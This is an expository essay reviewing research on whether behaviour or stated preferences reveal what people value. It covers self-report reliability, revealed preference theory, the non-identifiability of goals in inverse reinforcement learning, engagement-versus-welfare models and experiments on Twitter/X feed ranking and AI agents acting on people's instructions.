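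The size of the error depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. Lee and colleagues counted a comment as severely toxic if software predicted that nine in ten people would find it so. With a threshold of five in ten, 33 per cent of accounts qualify and the average guess is only 8 points too high. But participants in the second study were good at picking out comments that met the strict definition, so misunderstanding it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the error.

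People felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country when the researchers told them the true figures. They were also more likely to recognise that other Americans don't want harmful content either. Their general trust in human nature did not change. The false belief could easily contribute to the spiral of silence, since someone who thinks four in ten users are abusive has a good reason not to post.

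This is a form of pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that others don't share their private views. *Perception and misperception of social corrections* found it outside the United States too, in Britain and the Arab Gulf states, where people misjudged how others felt about challenging sexism and exclusion online. In a 2024 review, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than offline norms (abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*).

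*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* applies the problem to machines that learn how to behave from the preferences people express. If most members of a community privately dislike a custom but follow it because they think everyone else approves, a robot that learns from them will follow it too. A survey may not reveal their dislike, because they may be as reluctant to admit it to a researcher as to their neighbours. The posts and the survey answers would then agree, and both would be misleading.

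### What a weak correlation can tell us

Researchers can compare people's estimates of how much time they spend online with automatic logs. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 such comparisons and found an average correlation of only 0.38. They also examined 49 comparisons of average use. People's average estimate was within 5 per cent of the log in just three of these, and half of the other 46 estimates were too high and half too low.

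The correlation between self-reports and logs doesn't show how accurate the self-reports are on average. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported using four platforms for an average of 146 minutes a day, while the logs recorded 102. If every student had overestimated by exactly 44 minutes, the correlation would have been perfect. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents reported an average of 1.63 hours of social media a day just after a period of tracking, and the tracker had recorded 1.64. The averages could match this closely even if most of the individual answers were wrong.

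Psychologists find even weaker links when they compare what people say about themselves with how they perform on tests. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for traits including self-control, empathy and willingness to take risks. They blame part of this on unreliable tests. Reliability depends on how much people differ from each other compared with the random error in their scores:

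reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

In the Stroop task, for example, people have to name the colour of the ink when the word "green" appears in red. Almost everyone slows down by a similar amount, which is excellent for showing that the effect exists but makes it hard to tell one person from another. Unreliability in either measure then lowers the correlation between them:

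observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.57, the average Schwartz reported for his shortest one, and a score based on someone's posts has a reliability of 0.30. Even if both measured exactly the same value, they would correlate at only 0.41. If a study found a correlation of 0.20, correcting for the unreliability of both measures would raise it to about 0.48. Joseph's team judged each person's view of a subject from a single tweet, which is probably an unreliable measure, so several tweets per person might have matched the surveys better. But more tweets would not reveal an opinion that someone never posts.

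Unreliable measurement seldom fully explains the disagreement. If the logs in Parry's analysis had a reliability of 0.9 and people's estimates had 0.6, correcting for this would raise the correlation between them only from 0.38 to 0.52. Dang and colleagues note that some reliable tests still barely match what people say about themselves, because the two measure different things. For instance, people with manipulative or callous personalities do as well as others on tests of empathy but describe themselves as less empathetic. They seem able to understand how others feel, but less inclined to. Neither measure is wrong, but calling both "empathy" wrongly implies that they should agree.

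A weak correlation therefore shows that two measures are not interchangeable, but it can't show which one to trust. Parry and colleagues make the same point, though they consider logs more trustworthy than memory for time spent online, because logs record that time directly. That reason doesn't apply to values, which no log records directly.

### How to decide between them

One option is to add more methods and see which ones agree. In *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys*, Cernat, Keusch and colleagues (2024) measured five phone activities, such as calling and browsing, among about 1,800 people in Germany, using three types of survey question and two types of tracking data. They then used a statistical model to separate what all the methods had in common from what was specific to each, without assuming that any of them was correct.

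Only about 35 per cent of the variation reflected the activity itself. The tracking data were better overall, especially for browsing and social media, but poor for text messages and photographs. The trackers recorded which apps people opened but not what they did in them, and people could pause the tracking or use another device. When the researchers analysed the surveys and the tracking data separately, both looked much better, because measures of the same type share the same faults. Ten ways of scoring someone's tweets could likewise agree with one another and still miss what that person won't say in public. Another method is useful only if it can fail for different reasons, as a friend's description or a private diary would.

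Researchers can also check which measure better predicts what people later do. In the study of 495 adolescents, tracked and self-reported use were both linked to behaviour problems, but only self-reported use was linked to symptoms such as anxiety and to video game addiction. That suggests the self-reports contain information the tracker missed. But researchers often measure addiction by questionnaire too, and a teenager who feels bad about gaming may report both more use and more signs of addiction.

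Predicting more of the same behaviour proves little, as with the woman's late-night videos. A fairer test would use decisions that people had time to think about, such as how to vote, whether to move closer to ageing parents or whether to take a better-paid job with longer hours. Even these decisions can mislead. Some of the people who said in Joseph's survey that they would refuse a vaccine, but later had one, may have changed their minds, while others may only have wanted to keep their jobs.

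The most direct approach is to show people the disagreement and ask them about it. Wang's team asked participants to describe particular posts and compare them with what they really thought, much as Barua's browser extension asked viewers what they wanted from their feeds. In Joseph's study, nobody showed the exhausted parents their tweets next to their survey answers, though many of them could probably have explained the contradiction in a sentence.

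A correction of this kind is still self-reported, so it is open to the same doubts as any survey answer. A parent who has just reread an angry tweet may play down how much she resented the lockdown. But researchers can test corrections the same way as the original measures, by checking whether they predict the parent's later decisions better than either the tweet or the first survey answer did.

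## Can behaviour alone settle what people value?

Many economists have tried to learn what people want without asking them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumer demand that needs only prices and purchases. Economists had previously explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction that goods were supposed to bring. But nobody could observe utility, and inferring it from purchases made the explanation circular. Samuelson's approach grew into revealed preference theory.

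### What a purchase reveals

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. But if she can't afford butter, buying margarine doesn't show that she prefers it to butter.

Suppose a shopper spends £10 on fruit in each of two weeks:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
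|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £10 | £8 |

In each week she could have bought the other basket and still had £2 to spend on more fruit. Judging by her choices, she ranked the basket with four pears above the other in week 1 and below it in week 2. No stable ranking in which more fruit is better than less could produce both choices.

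Inconsistencies can also be spread over several purchases. A shopper might choose A over B, B over C and C over A without directly reversing any one choice. A 1967 theorem by Afriat covers all such cases, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that grew out of it. According to the theorem, purchases fit a consumer who maximises a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. A preference is strict if the rejected basket would have cost less than the chosen one.

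A shopper who passes this test behaves as if she had a stable ranking, but we may not know which one. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes that a finite set of choices can fit several rankings. Some purchases can't fail the test. If the shopper had bought six apples and two pears in week 1, and two apples and six pears in week 2, each basket would have cost £14 in the other week. She could never have chosen between the two baskets, so her choices couldn't conflict.

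A video app's log is usually worse evidence of what someone values than a shopping receipt. The videos are free, so the viewer mainly spends time, and the log doesn't list what else she could have done with it. If the next video starts by itself, she may not have chosen it.

Even a perfect record of people's choices would leave out their reasons. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory treats consistency as a property of the choices themselves, whatever the motivation behind them. The theory also does not imply that people are better off with what they choose. Economists who use it to measure welfare have to add that assumption, and Dalton and Ghosal point out that standard welfare economics assumes revealed preferences match a person's best interests.

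### Commitments and manners

The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected to the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a friend out of sympathy feels better too, because the friend's trouble made her unhappy. Commitment means doing what one thinks is right even if it leaves one worse off. For example, a man might boycott the best bakery in town because it mistreats its staff. Judging by his purchases alone, he would appear to prefer worse bread. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) highlights Sen's claim that a choice may be a compromise between many considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

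Social rules can make sensible people fail the consistency test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing. She politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, even though she doesn't take the orange. In another of its examples, a visitor prefers staying for tea to going home, until his friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He leaves in a hurry because he has learned something about his friend from the offer.

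One reply is to describe the options more finely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two pieces of fruit, so Erna can consistently refuse the first and accept the second. But this works only because we know about table manners. An analyst who saw only which fruit she took would have no reason to choose that description. And if analysts could redescribe options whenever they liked, no behaviour would count as inconsistent.

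Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, reply more boldly that standard economics isn't about mental processes. On this view, a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, so the man who boycotts the bakery does prefer the worse bread, in the only sense economists need. This view is reasonable for forecasting bread sales. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Thoma and Vredenburgh, who argue that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice out of their models.

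The reply protects the theory by leaving out the goal behind the pattern, which is the part that matters for inferring values. Beliefs also complicate the inference. The encyclopedia describes an argument, associated with the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that a choice such as what to study depends on what someone expects the course to lead to. If a student expects law school to lead to a quiet life, her enrolment tells us little about her values until we know what she believes. Schipper, replying to Gul and Pesendorfer, argues that standard economics itself has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal.

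Sen's remedy in *Rational Fools* was to describe people by more than one ranking, adding "metarankings" that rank preferences themselves. A woman who watches videos until two in the morning may prefer another video to sleep, yet wish she preferred sleep. A log of her viewing could show the preference but not the wish.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to keep welfare judgements tied to choices without assuming that people are consistent. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, a criterion of this kind never overrules choice. But it often gives no answer. It can't rank the apple against nothing for Erna, since she picks each in some circumstances. It also ranks scrolling above sleep for someone who cannot stop scrolling and so never goes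 to bed while there is something left to watch.

An analyst cannot leave out the choices that were mistakes without already knowing what the person really wanted, which is what she was hoping to learn from the choices.

### Many goals, one behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this circularity is for inverse reinforcement learning, in which software observes what someone does and tries to infer their goal. The paper represents a goal as a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1.

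To be generous to the observer, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Call this complete pattern of behaviour π. A person gets from a goal to behaviour through some mixture of reasoning, habit and error, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. If *R* is the goal and *p* is the planner, then:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer knows people's behaviour, π, and wants to find their values, *R*, but doesn't know *p*, the process that turns values into behaviour. This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only their sum.

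Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, because it also depends on a person's planner, the process that turns goals into actions. One possible planner ignores its goal and always produces the observed behaviour. Someone with this planner who wanted only to collect stamps would act exactly as the observed person does, and the same holds for every other goal. This could be harmful if an AI system acts on its guess about the person's goal. Whatever the system does, the person might have a goal for which the resulting loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

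Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Here, an explanation is a goal and a planner that produces the behaviour π when run on that goal. Adding a line or two to a program that describes the goal and planner turns it into a program for π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.

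Some absurd explanations are almost that short. The person may have no goal and a planner that just outputs π. Her goal may be to do whatever she does, with a score of 1 for each act she performs and 0 for any other, and a planner that always picks the highest score, which would mean that nobody ever makes a mistake. Or her goal may be to avoid everything she does, with a planner that always picks the lowest score.

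A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how the person errs. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include how strongly each of these biases affects her. π contains the results of her biases but doesn't show which choices were errors.

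Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language the believable explanation would be the shortest. The shortest description of a person's behaviour may contain something like goals, since people have them, but we couldn't tell from its shortness which part to call the goal and which part to call the error.

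They can prove something simpler about opposite goals. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats each goal as if it were the reverse, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

If a person wanted the opposite of everything we think she wants, but her mistakes about how to get it exactly reversed her choices, she would behave the same way. Describing her like this adds only two minus signs, one to her goals and one to how she pursues them, so simplicity cannot distinguish what she wants from its reverse.

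Armstrong and Mindermann give a fairly natural example of how the same behaviour can fit opposite values. Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win his money and have reasoned from the odds that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them.

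### Three people who scroll for an hour

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla each watch videos from eleven until midnight, and their logs are identical.

| | Goal | How the goal leads to an hour of videos | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | To enjoy an hour of videos | She does what she wants to do | More good videos |
| Ben | To watch for ten minutes, then sleep | Impulse overrides his plan | An easier way to stop |
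| Carla | To feel calm the next day | She wrongly believes that scrolling relaxes her | Learning how she feels afterwards |

A system that gives all three of them more videos helps Ana, makes things worse for Ben and leaves Carla with her mistake.

Observing the three for longer would not by itself settle what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything they would ever do, and still cannot identify their goals. Suppose Ben installs an app that blocks videos after eleven, or Carla stops scrolling once she has kept a diary of her moods. In practice we would find this convincing. But to treat the blocker as a sign of what Ben really wants, we have to assume that he was thinking clearly when he installed it and not when he was scrolling. Someone else could say that he installed it in a fit of guilt after reading a newspaper article, and that the scrolling shows what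 he enjoys.

### Assumptions that restore the inference

Inferring people's values from their behaviour requires assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and observation alone can't supply them.

A common one in AI research is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them and make random errors:

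probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × its value to the person)

Here β is how reliably the person chooses well. If Ben scrolls instead of sleeping on nine nights out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the difference in value between scrolling and sleep is ln 9 / β. His behaviour fits equally well with scrolling being worth 2.2 units more than sleep (β = 1), 4.4 units more (β = 0.5), or 2.2 units less (β = −1, meaning he reliably chooses badly).

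Ruling out negative values of β removes the mirror-image explanation, and the assumption is easy to accept because hardly anyone believes that people systematically defeat their own aims. But it still leads to the wrong conclusion about Ben, because his errors aren't random. He makes the same one every night, and under the formula, each repetition is further evidence that he wants to scroll.

Researchers can instead build particular biases into the model, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, and estimate these together with the person's goals. The biases come from psychology experiments, which depend on assumptions of their own. We call it a bias when someone's social security number affects how much they will pay for wine because we assume nobody wants it to. That assumption is safe, but it is less safe to assume that an hour of pleasure at midnight counts for less than being rested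 at breakfast.

We could also ask Ben what his goal is and treat his answer as a report of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such answers can count either as people's privileged knowledge of their own minds or as just more behaviour. Only the first reading helps settle what Ben values, and choosing it is another assumption. It also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

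In everyday life we can judge what other people want, and we often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. AI developers could try to identify these assumptions and build them into their systems, but people agree only partly. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

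A developer might also look at how the behaviour comes about. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she folds when she expects to lose or when she expects to win. We would still need to know what each part of the program stood for, and that is much harder with a brain.

Inferring values can still work despite the theorem, because analysts can start with assumptions, some of which are hardly open to dispute. But the theorem shows that an analyst who claims to have found people's values in their behaviour alone has used an assumption that didn't come from the data. The important disagreements will probably be over cases like Ben's, where a person's impulses conflict with his considered judgement.

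### A model with impulse and judgement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make an explicit assumption about this conflict and derive its consequences. They compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had finished the salad instead, serving more would probably have been right.

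Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive part, system 1, and a considered part, system 2. After each post or video, she continues to the next one on impulse with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app at all. Her welfare in the model includes only what system 2 values.

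A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the first video is worth 5 units to Ben. He wants nothing after that, so each later video costs him 0.5 units in lost sleep. He always sees the first video, sees a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. These probabilities add up to:

expected number of videos = 1 / (1 − *p*)

All but the first are unwanted, and their expected number is *p* / (1 − *p*), so:

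expected value = 5 − 0.5 × *p* / (1 − *p*)

| Probability that impulse continues the session | Expected videos | Expected value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −4.5 |

If the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, so that *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the average session becomes four times as long. An analyst who took viewing as a sign of preference would report a great success, even though Ben now loses 4.5 units per visit instead of gaining 3.

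Visits vary a lot around these averages. Ben loses out whenever he watches more than 11 videos in a visit. This happens on about one visit in twelve when *p* is 0.8, and on 57 per cent of visits when *p* is 0.95.

In the full model, however, Ben would not keep coming back to lose 4.5 units. Judgement correctly predicts how a visit will go on average, and keeps him away if he can expect a loss. Here that happens once *p* passes 10/11, or about 0.91, where the average session is 11 videos and the value of a visit is zero. If a platform kept raising *p*, Ben's sessions would grow longer until he suddenly quit. If it stopped just before that point, it would get the longest sessions it could from him, and he would gain almost nothing from them. Ben would lose the 4.5 units only if he misjudged how a visit would go, or came across the videos without deciding to visit, for instance because a friend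 had shared one on another site.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy. It fails because it can measure how long they stay but not how much they benefit. A company that earns money from viewing time would have an additional reason to raise *p*, but the platform can make this error without that incentive.

### When longer sessions are better

In Ben's example, judgement is satisfied after one video. The full model also has a probability *q*, called the span, that judgement still wants more after each item. If *v* is the average value of a wanted item and *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time, then for anyone who visits:

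expected items = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

expected value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

In each formula, one term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the other covers the part where only impulse keeps her there. Ben's example has *q* = 0, *v* = 5.5 and *W* = 0.5. Starting from *p* = 0.8, the platform could lengthen his average session from five videos to six in two ways:

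| | Expected videos | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 |
| Stronger impulse (*p* = 0.83) | 6 | 2.5 |
| More lasting interest (*q* = 0.5) | 6 | 8 |

The platform records the same 20 per cent rise in engagement either way. In one case Ben is slightly worse off, and in the other he gains more than twice as much from each visit as before.

More engagement therefore means more welfare when people stay longer because they want more of the content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item, a platform that maximises engagement will come close to maximising welfare. They also prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

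The second problem can occur even when no one acts on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap. A single video might show her how and be worth 5 units to her after allowing for her time. A series of four videos, each worth 1 unit on the same measure, would keep her watching four times as long but be worth only 4 units in total.

Moreish videos, which are hard to stop watching, may also be more enjoyable. If enjoyment rises fast enough with moreishness, engagement and welfare can increase together for a while before they diverge.

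Session lengths alone can't show a platform which situation it is in, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after their visits, which researchers have since tried in experiments with real feeds. If impulse is stronger than lasting interest (*p* greater than *q*), satisfaction will eventually fall as sessions get longer, because very long sessions are mostly unwanted. If *q* is greater, satisfaction will eventually rise. The platform could also count visitors. When sessions get longer but fewer people come, some users have probably decided that a visit isn't worth the risk of getting stuck.

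Changes to a platform's design can also help. If a platform inserts a suggested break and many people leave at once, impulse was probably keeping them there. If automatic play increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about how breaks and automatic play affect people, as well as on the data. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the designer supplies an assumption about the planner.

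The largest assumption is that considered judgement represents what the user actually wants. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt it openly, and it seems right for Ben. It helps less with Carla, because judgement in the model correctly predicts what a visit will be worth, and hers is wrong. The model also leaves out habits that grow with use. And it could misrepresent Ana if she enjoys her hour of videos but has come to believe that respectable people spend their evenings reading. She might then say in a survey that the hour was not well spent, and a platform that relied on her answer would start treating her like Ben.

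## Do people want what their clicks suggest, and is it better to ask them?

A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement assumes that people want more of whatever they click on, reply to or watch. One way to test this is to show people the posts the ranking would have chosen for them and ask whether they want more posts like those. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023.

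### What Twitter's ranking chose

Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the writer expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the side they opposed.

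Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in both feeds, so any extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the ranking.

| Rating | Ranked feed minus latest tweets (standard deviations) | Chance that a ranked tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the writer expressed | +0.47 | 63% |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | 58% |
| Hostility to the other party | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
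| Reader wants more like it, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |

The last column is a rough conversion that treats the ratings as bell curves of equal width, so 50 per cent means no difference.

The ranked feed showed much angrier tweets than a feed of the latest tweets from accounts people followed, but people wanted its tweets only slightly more. They wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, and the difference in anger was even larger for political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations. Since people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, the ranking must have offset this either by choosing better non-political tweets or by changing how many political tweets people saw.

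Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when they have the ranked feed, so it is clearly better by that measure. It is barely better overall, and worse on politics, when judged by what people say they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* attributes such gaps to the quick emotional reactions that dominate engagement data. But Milli and colleagues compared feeds rather than individual clicks, so their results don't show how often people click on tweets they would rather not have seen.

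### Later evidence from X

Twitter became X in July 2023, and its ranking system has changed since the audit. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code X published in 2025. The system still gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and predicts how the user will engage with each one, but X has added its own language model, Grok, which now helps label, moderate and rank posts. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the published code depends on a model, list or setting that X has kept private, so outsiders can't tell from the code whether today's ranking favours anger as much as the one in 2023 did.

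*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run a few months after the audit. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations.

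The extra use didn't detectably change people's life satisfaction, though a few weeks with a different feed may be too small a change to affect it. Hostility between the parties didn't detectably change either. In Milli's audit, readers felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, straight after reading the ranked tweets, so this reaction may fade or be too weak to change someone's general attitude.

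Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not reverse the political effects. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranking leads users to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after the switch. This complicates Milli's comparison, because people's chronological feeds include some accounts they follow only because the ranking once suggested them. The two feeds may therefore have been more alike than if people had found every account themselves.

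### Feeds built from people's answers

Milli's team also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. Each participant had rated about 20 tweets "yes" (1), "indifferent" (0) or "no" (−1), and the simulated feed consisted of the ten with the highest scores, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in the ranked feed.

It also contained less hostility, but almost all the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. For example, a Democrat's simulated feed would have fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans as the ranked feed. The tweets in the simulated feed had much the same effect on readers' feelings about the two parties as those in the ranked feed. Asking people what they wanted removed much of the anger but may have tilted the feed further towards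 views they already held.

The tilt may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. The ranking had picked about half of them, and people might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. But no participant had asked for that rule, so the improvement came from the researchers' judgement about what a good feed should contain.

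In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) got a more mixed result when they asked young Americans to design a whole feed. They first gave each person one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react instinctively. Each person then divided ten coins among eight posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them significantly more.

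The researchers then interviewed 20 people aged 19 to 24, all of whom had reacted to low-quality posts of a kind to which they gave no more than one coin. All but 4 of the 38 otherwise eligible people who took the test had shown this mismatch. But this doesn't show that young adults' clicks usually contradict their wishes, because half of the eight posts were low-quality and reacting to just one could be enough to count as a mismatch.

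In the interviews, participants picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), said which values should guide that user's feed, and then built the feed from a pool of 15 posts. Their feeds placed more trustworthy sources near the top than a ranking of the same posts by total engagement did. The feeds also leaned left, as the participants did on balance, whereas the engagement ranking leaned right. But the feeds mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did.

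Several things could explain why these feeds kept a mix of views despite their tilt, while Milli's simulated feed showed people less from the other side. Kim's team had balanced the pool, and almost a third of the participants were political independents. Participants were also choosing for somebody else, and had just listed the values the feed should serve. People can easily agree that a good feed includes both sides, yet answer "no" when a particular tweet from the other side appears. Their general agreement may be closer to their reflective preference, or it may only describe what a respectable feed looks like, as when Ana told the survey that her hour of videos was not well spent.

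### Helping people describe what they want

Language models can now build a feed from a written description, but people leave a lot out. One person asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was. Another asked for sports scores and got a feed mostly about soccer, which they didn't want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI interviewer could help people be more specific.

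In one study, 400 people were asked to describe a feed without help. About half then answered an interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics, and qualities such as tone. The rest wrote a second description after reading a short list of things to consider. Software built two feeds for each person, one from each description, using a pool of up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. Each person then compared the two feeds.

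| How people made the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written list of things to consider | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The 29 per cent who preferred the baseline were therefore choosing a feed based on their own unaided description. The experiment didn't compare either feed with an engagement-based one, so it shows that an interview works better than a blank box, but can't show whether asking people what they want works better than inferring it from their clicks.

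The improvement in individual posts was modest. People disliked 22 per cent of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 28 per cent in the feeds from their first descriptions. Some who preferred their first feed complained that the interview had made the second one repetitive. The interview also seems to have changed people's standards, because interviewed people rated posts from their own first descriptions lower than the other group did. They may have discovered what they really wanted, or become harder to please.

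### Predicting the next choice

An AI agent that makes decisions for someone could learn what they want from their instructions or from their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two using risky choices. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar lotteries on their behalf, and could look back at their choices while they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on one of their own choices or on one that an agent made for them, so they had good reason to take both the choices and the instructions seriously.

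| What the AI agent knew about the person | Share of the new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |

Agents given a person's past choices made correct predictions three percentage points more often than agents given the person's own instructions, or about one extra correct prediction in every 33. An agent given only two of the choices did as well as one given the instructions, provided the two weren't among the easiest.

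The AI-written instructions help to explain the gap. They did about as well as the choices, so words can convey most of the useful information, but people left much of it out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546.

Some patterns of choice are also hard to summarise. Suppose a woman prefers $30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so standard economic theory predicts that she will choose the same way both times. If she writes "avoid risk", her agent will get the first choice right and the second wrong. An agent given her past choices would see both preferences. Among people who showed no reversals of this kind, the two agents did not differ significantly. The advantage of past choices grew with the number of reversals.

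The test favours past choices in one respect, because it counts whatever people chose next as correct. Someone might instruct the agent to pick the lottery with the higher average payout, then get tired and pick the other one themselves. An agent that followed the instruction would lose a point, even if the person would have been happier with its decision. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when choices and statements diverge, for instance because of temptation. Ben's phone at midnight is more tempting than a small lottery, so his choices and instructions would probably diverge much more.

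Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of the two agents should act for them. Where one was more accurate, only 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. An agent can be given both a person's choices and their instructions, but these sometimes conflict. When they pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. A developer who picks one model over the other therefore also affects how much people's instructions count relative to their choices, perhaps without realising it.

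### Stated interests and clicks

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), an audit of six months of records from a mobile news app, also used behaviour as the standard. For 77 per cent of 698 readers, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had selected in the app.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many readers click most on the same popular category. When Park shuffled the profiles so that each reader had somebody else's interests, the figure was still 62 per cent. Using readers' real interests closed only about two-fifths of the gap between 62 per cent and a perfect score.

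Park also measured how far each reader's interests overlapped with their three most-clicked categories:

overlap = categories on both lists / categories on either list

If a reader selects politics, science and sport, but clicks most on politics, crime and celebrities, one of the five categories is on both lists, so the overlap is 0.2. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled profiles. Part of the mismatch comes from readers with few recorded clicks, since the average rose to 0.30 among those with at least five.

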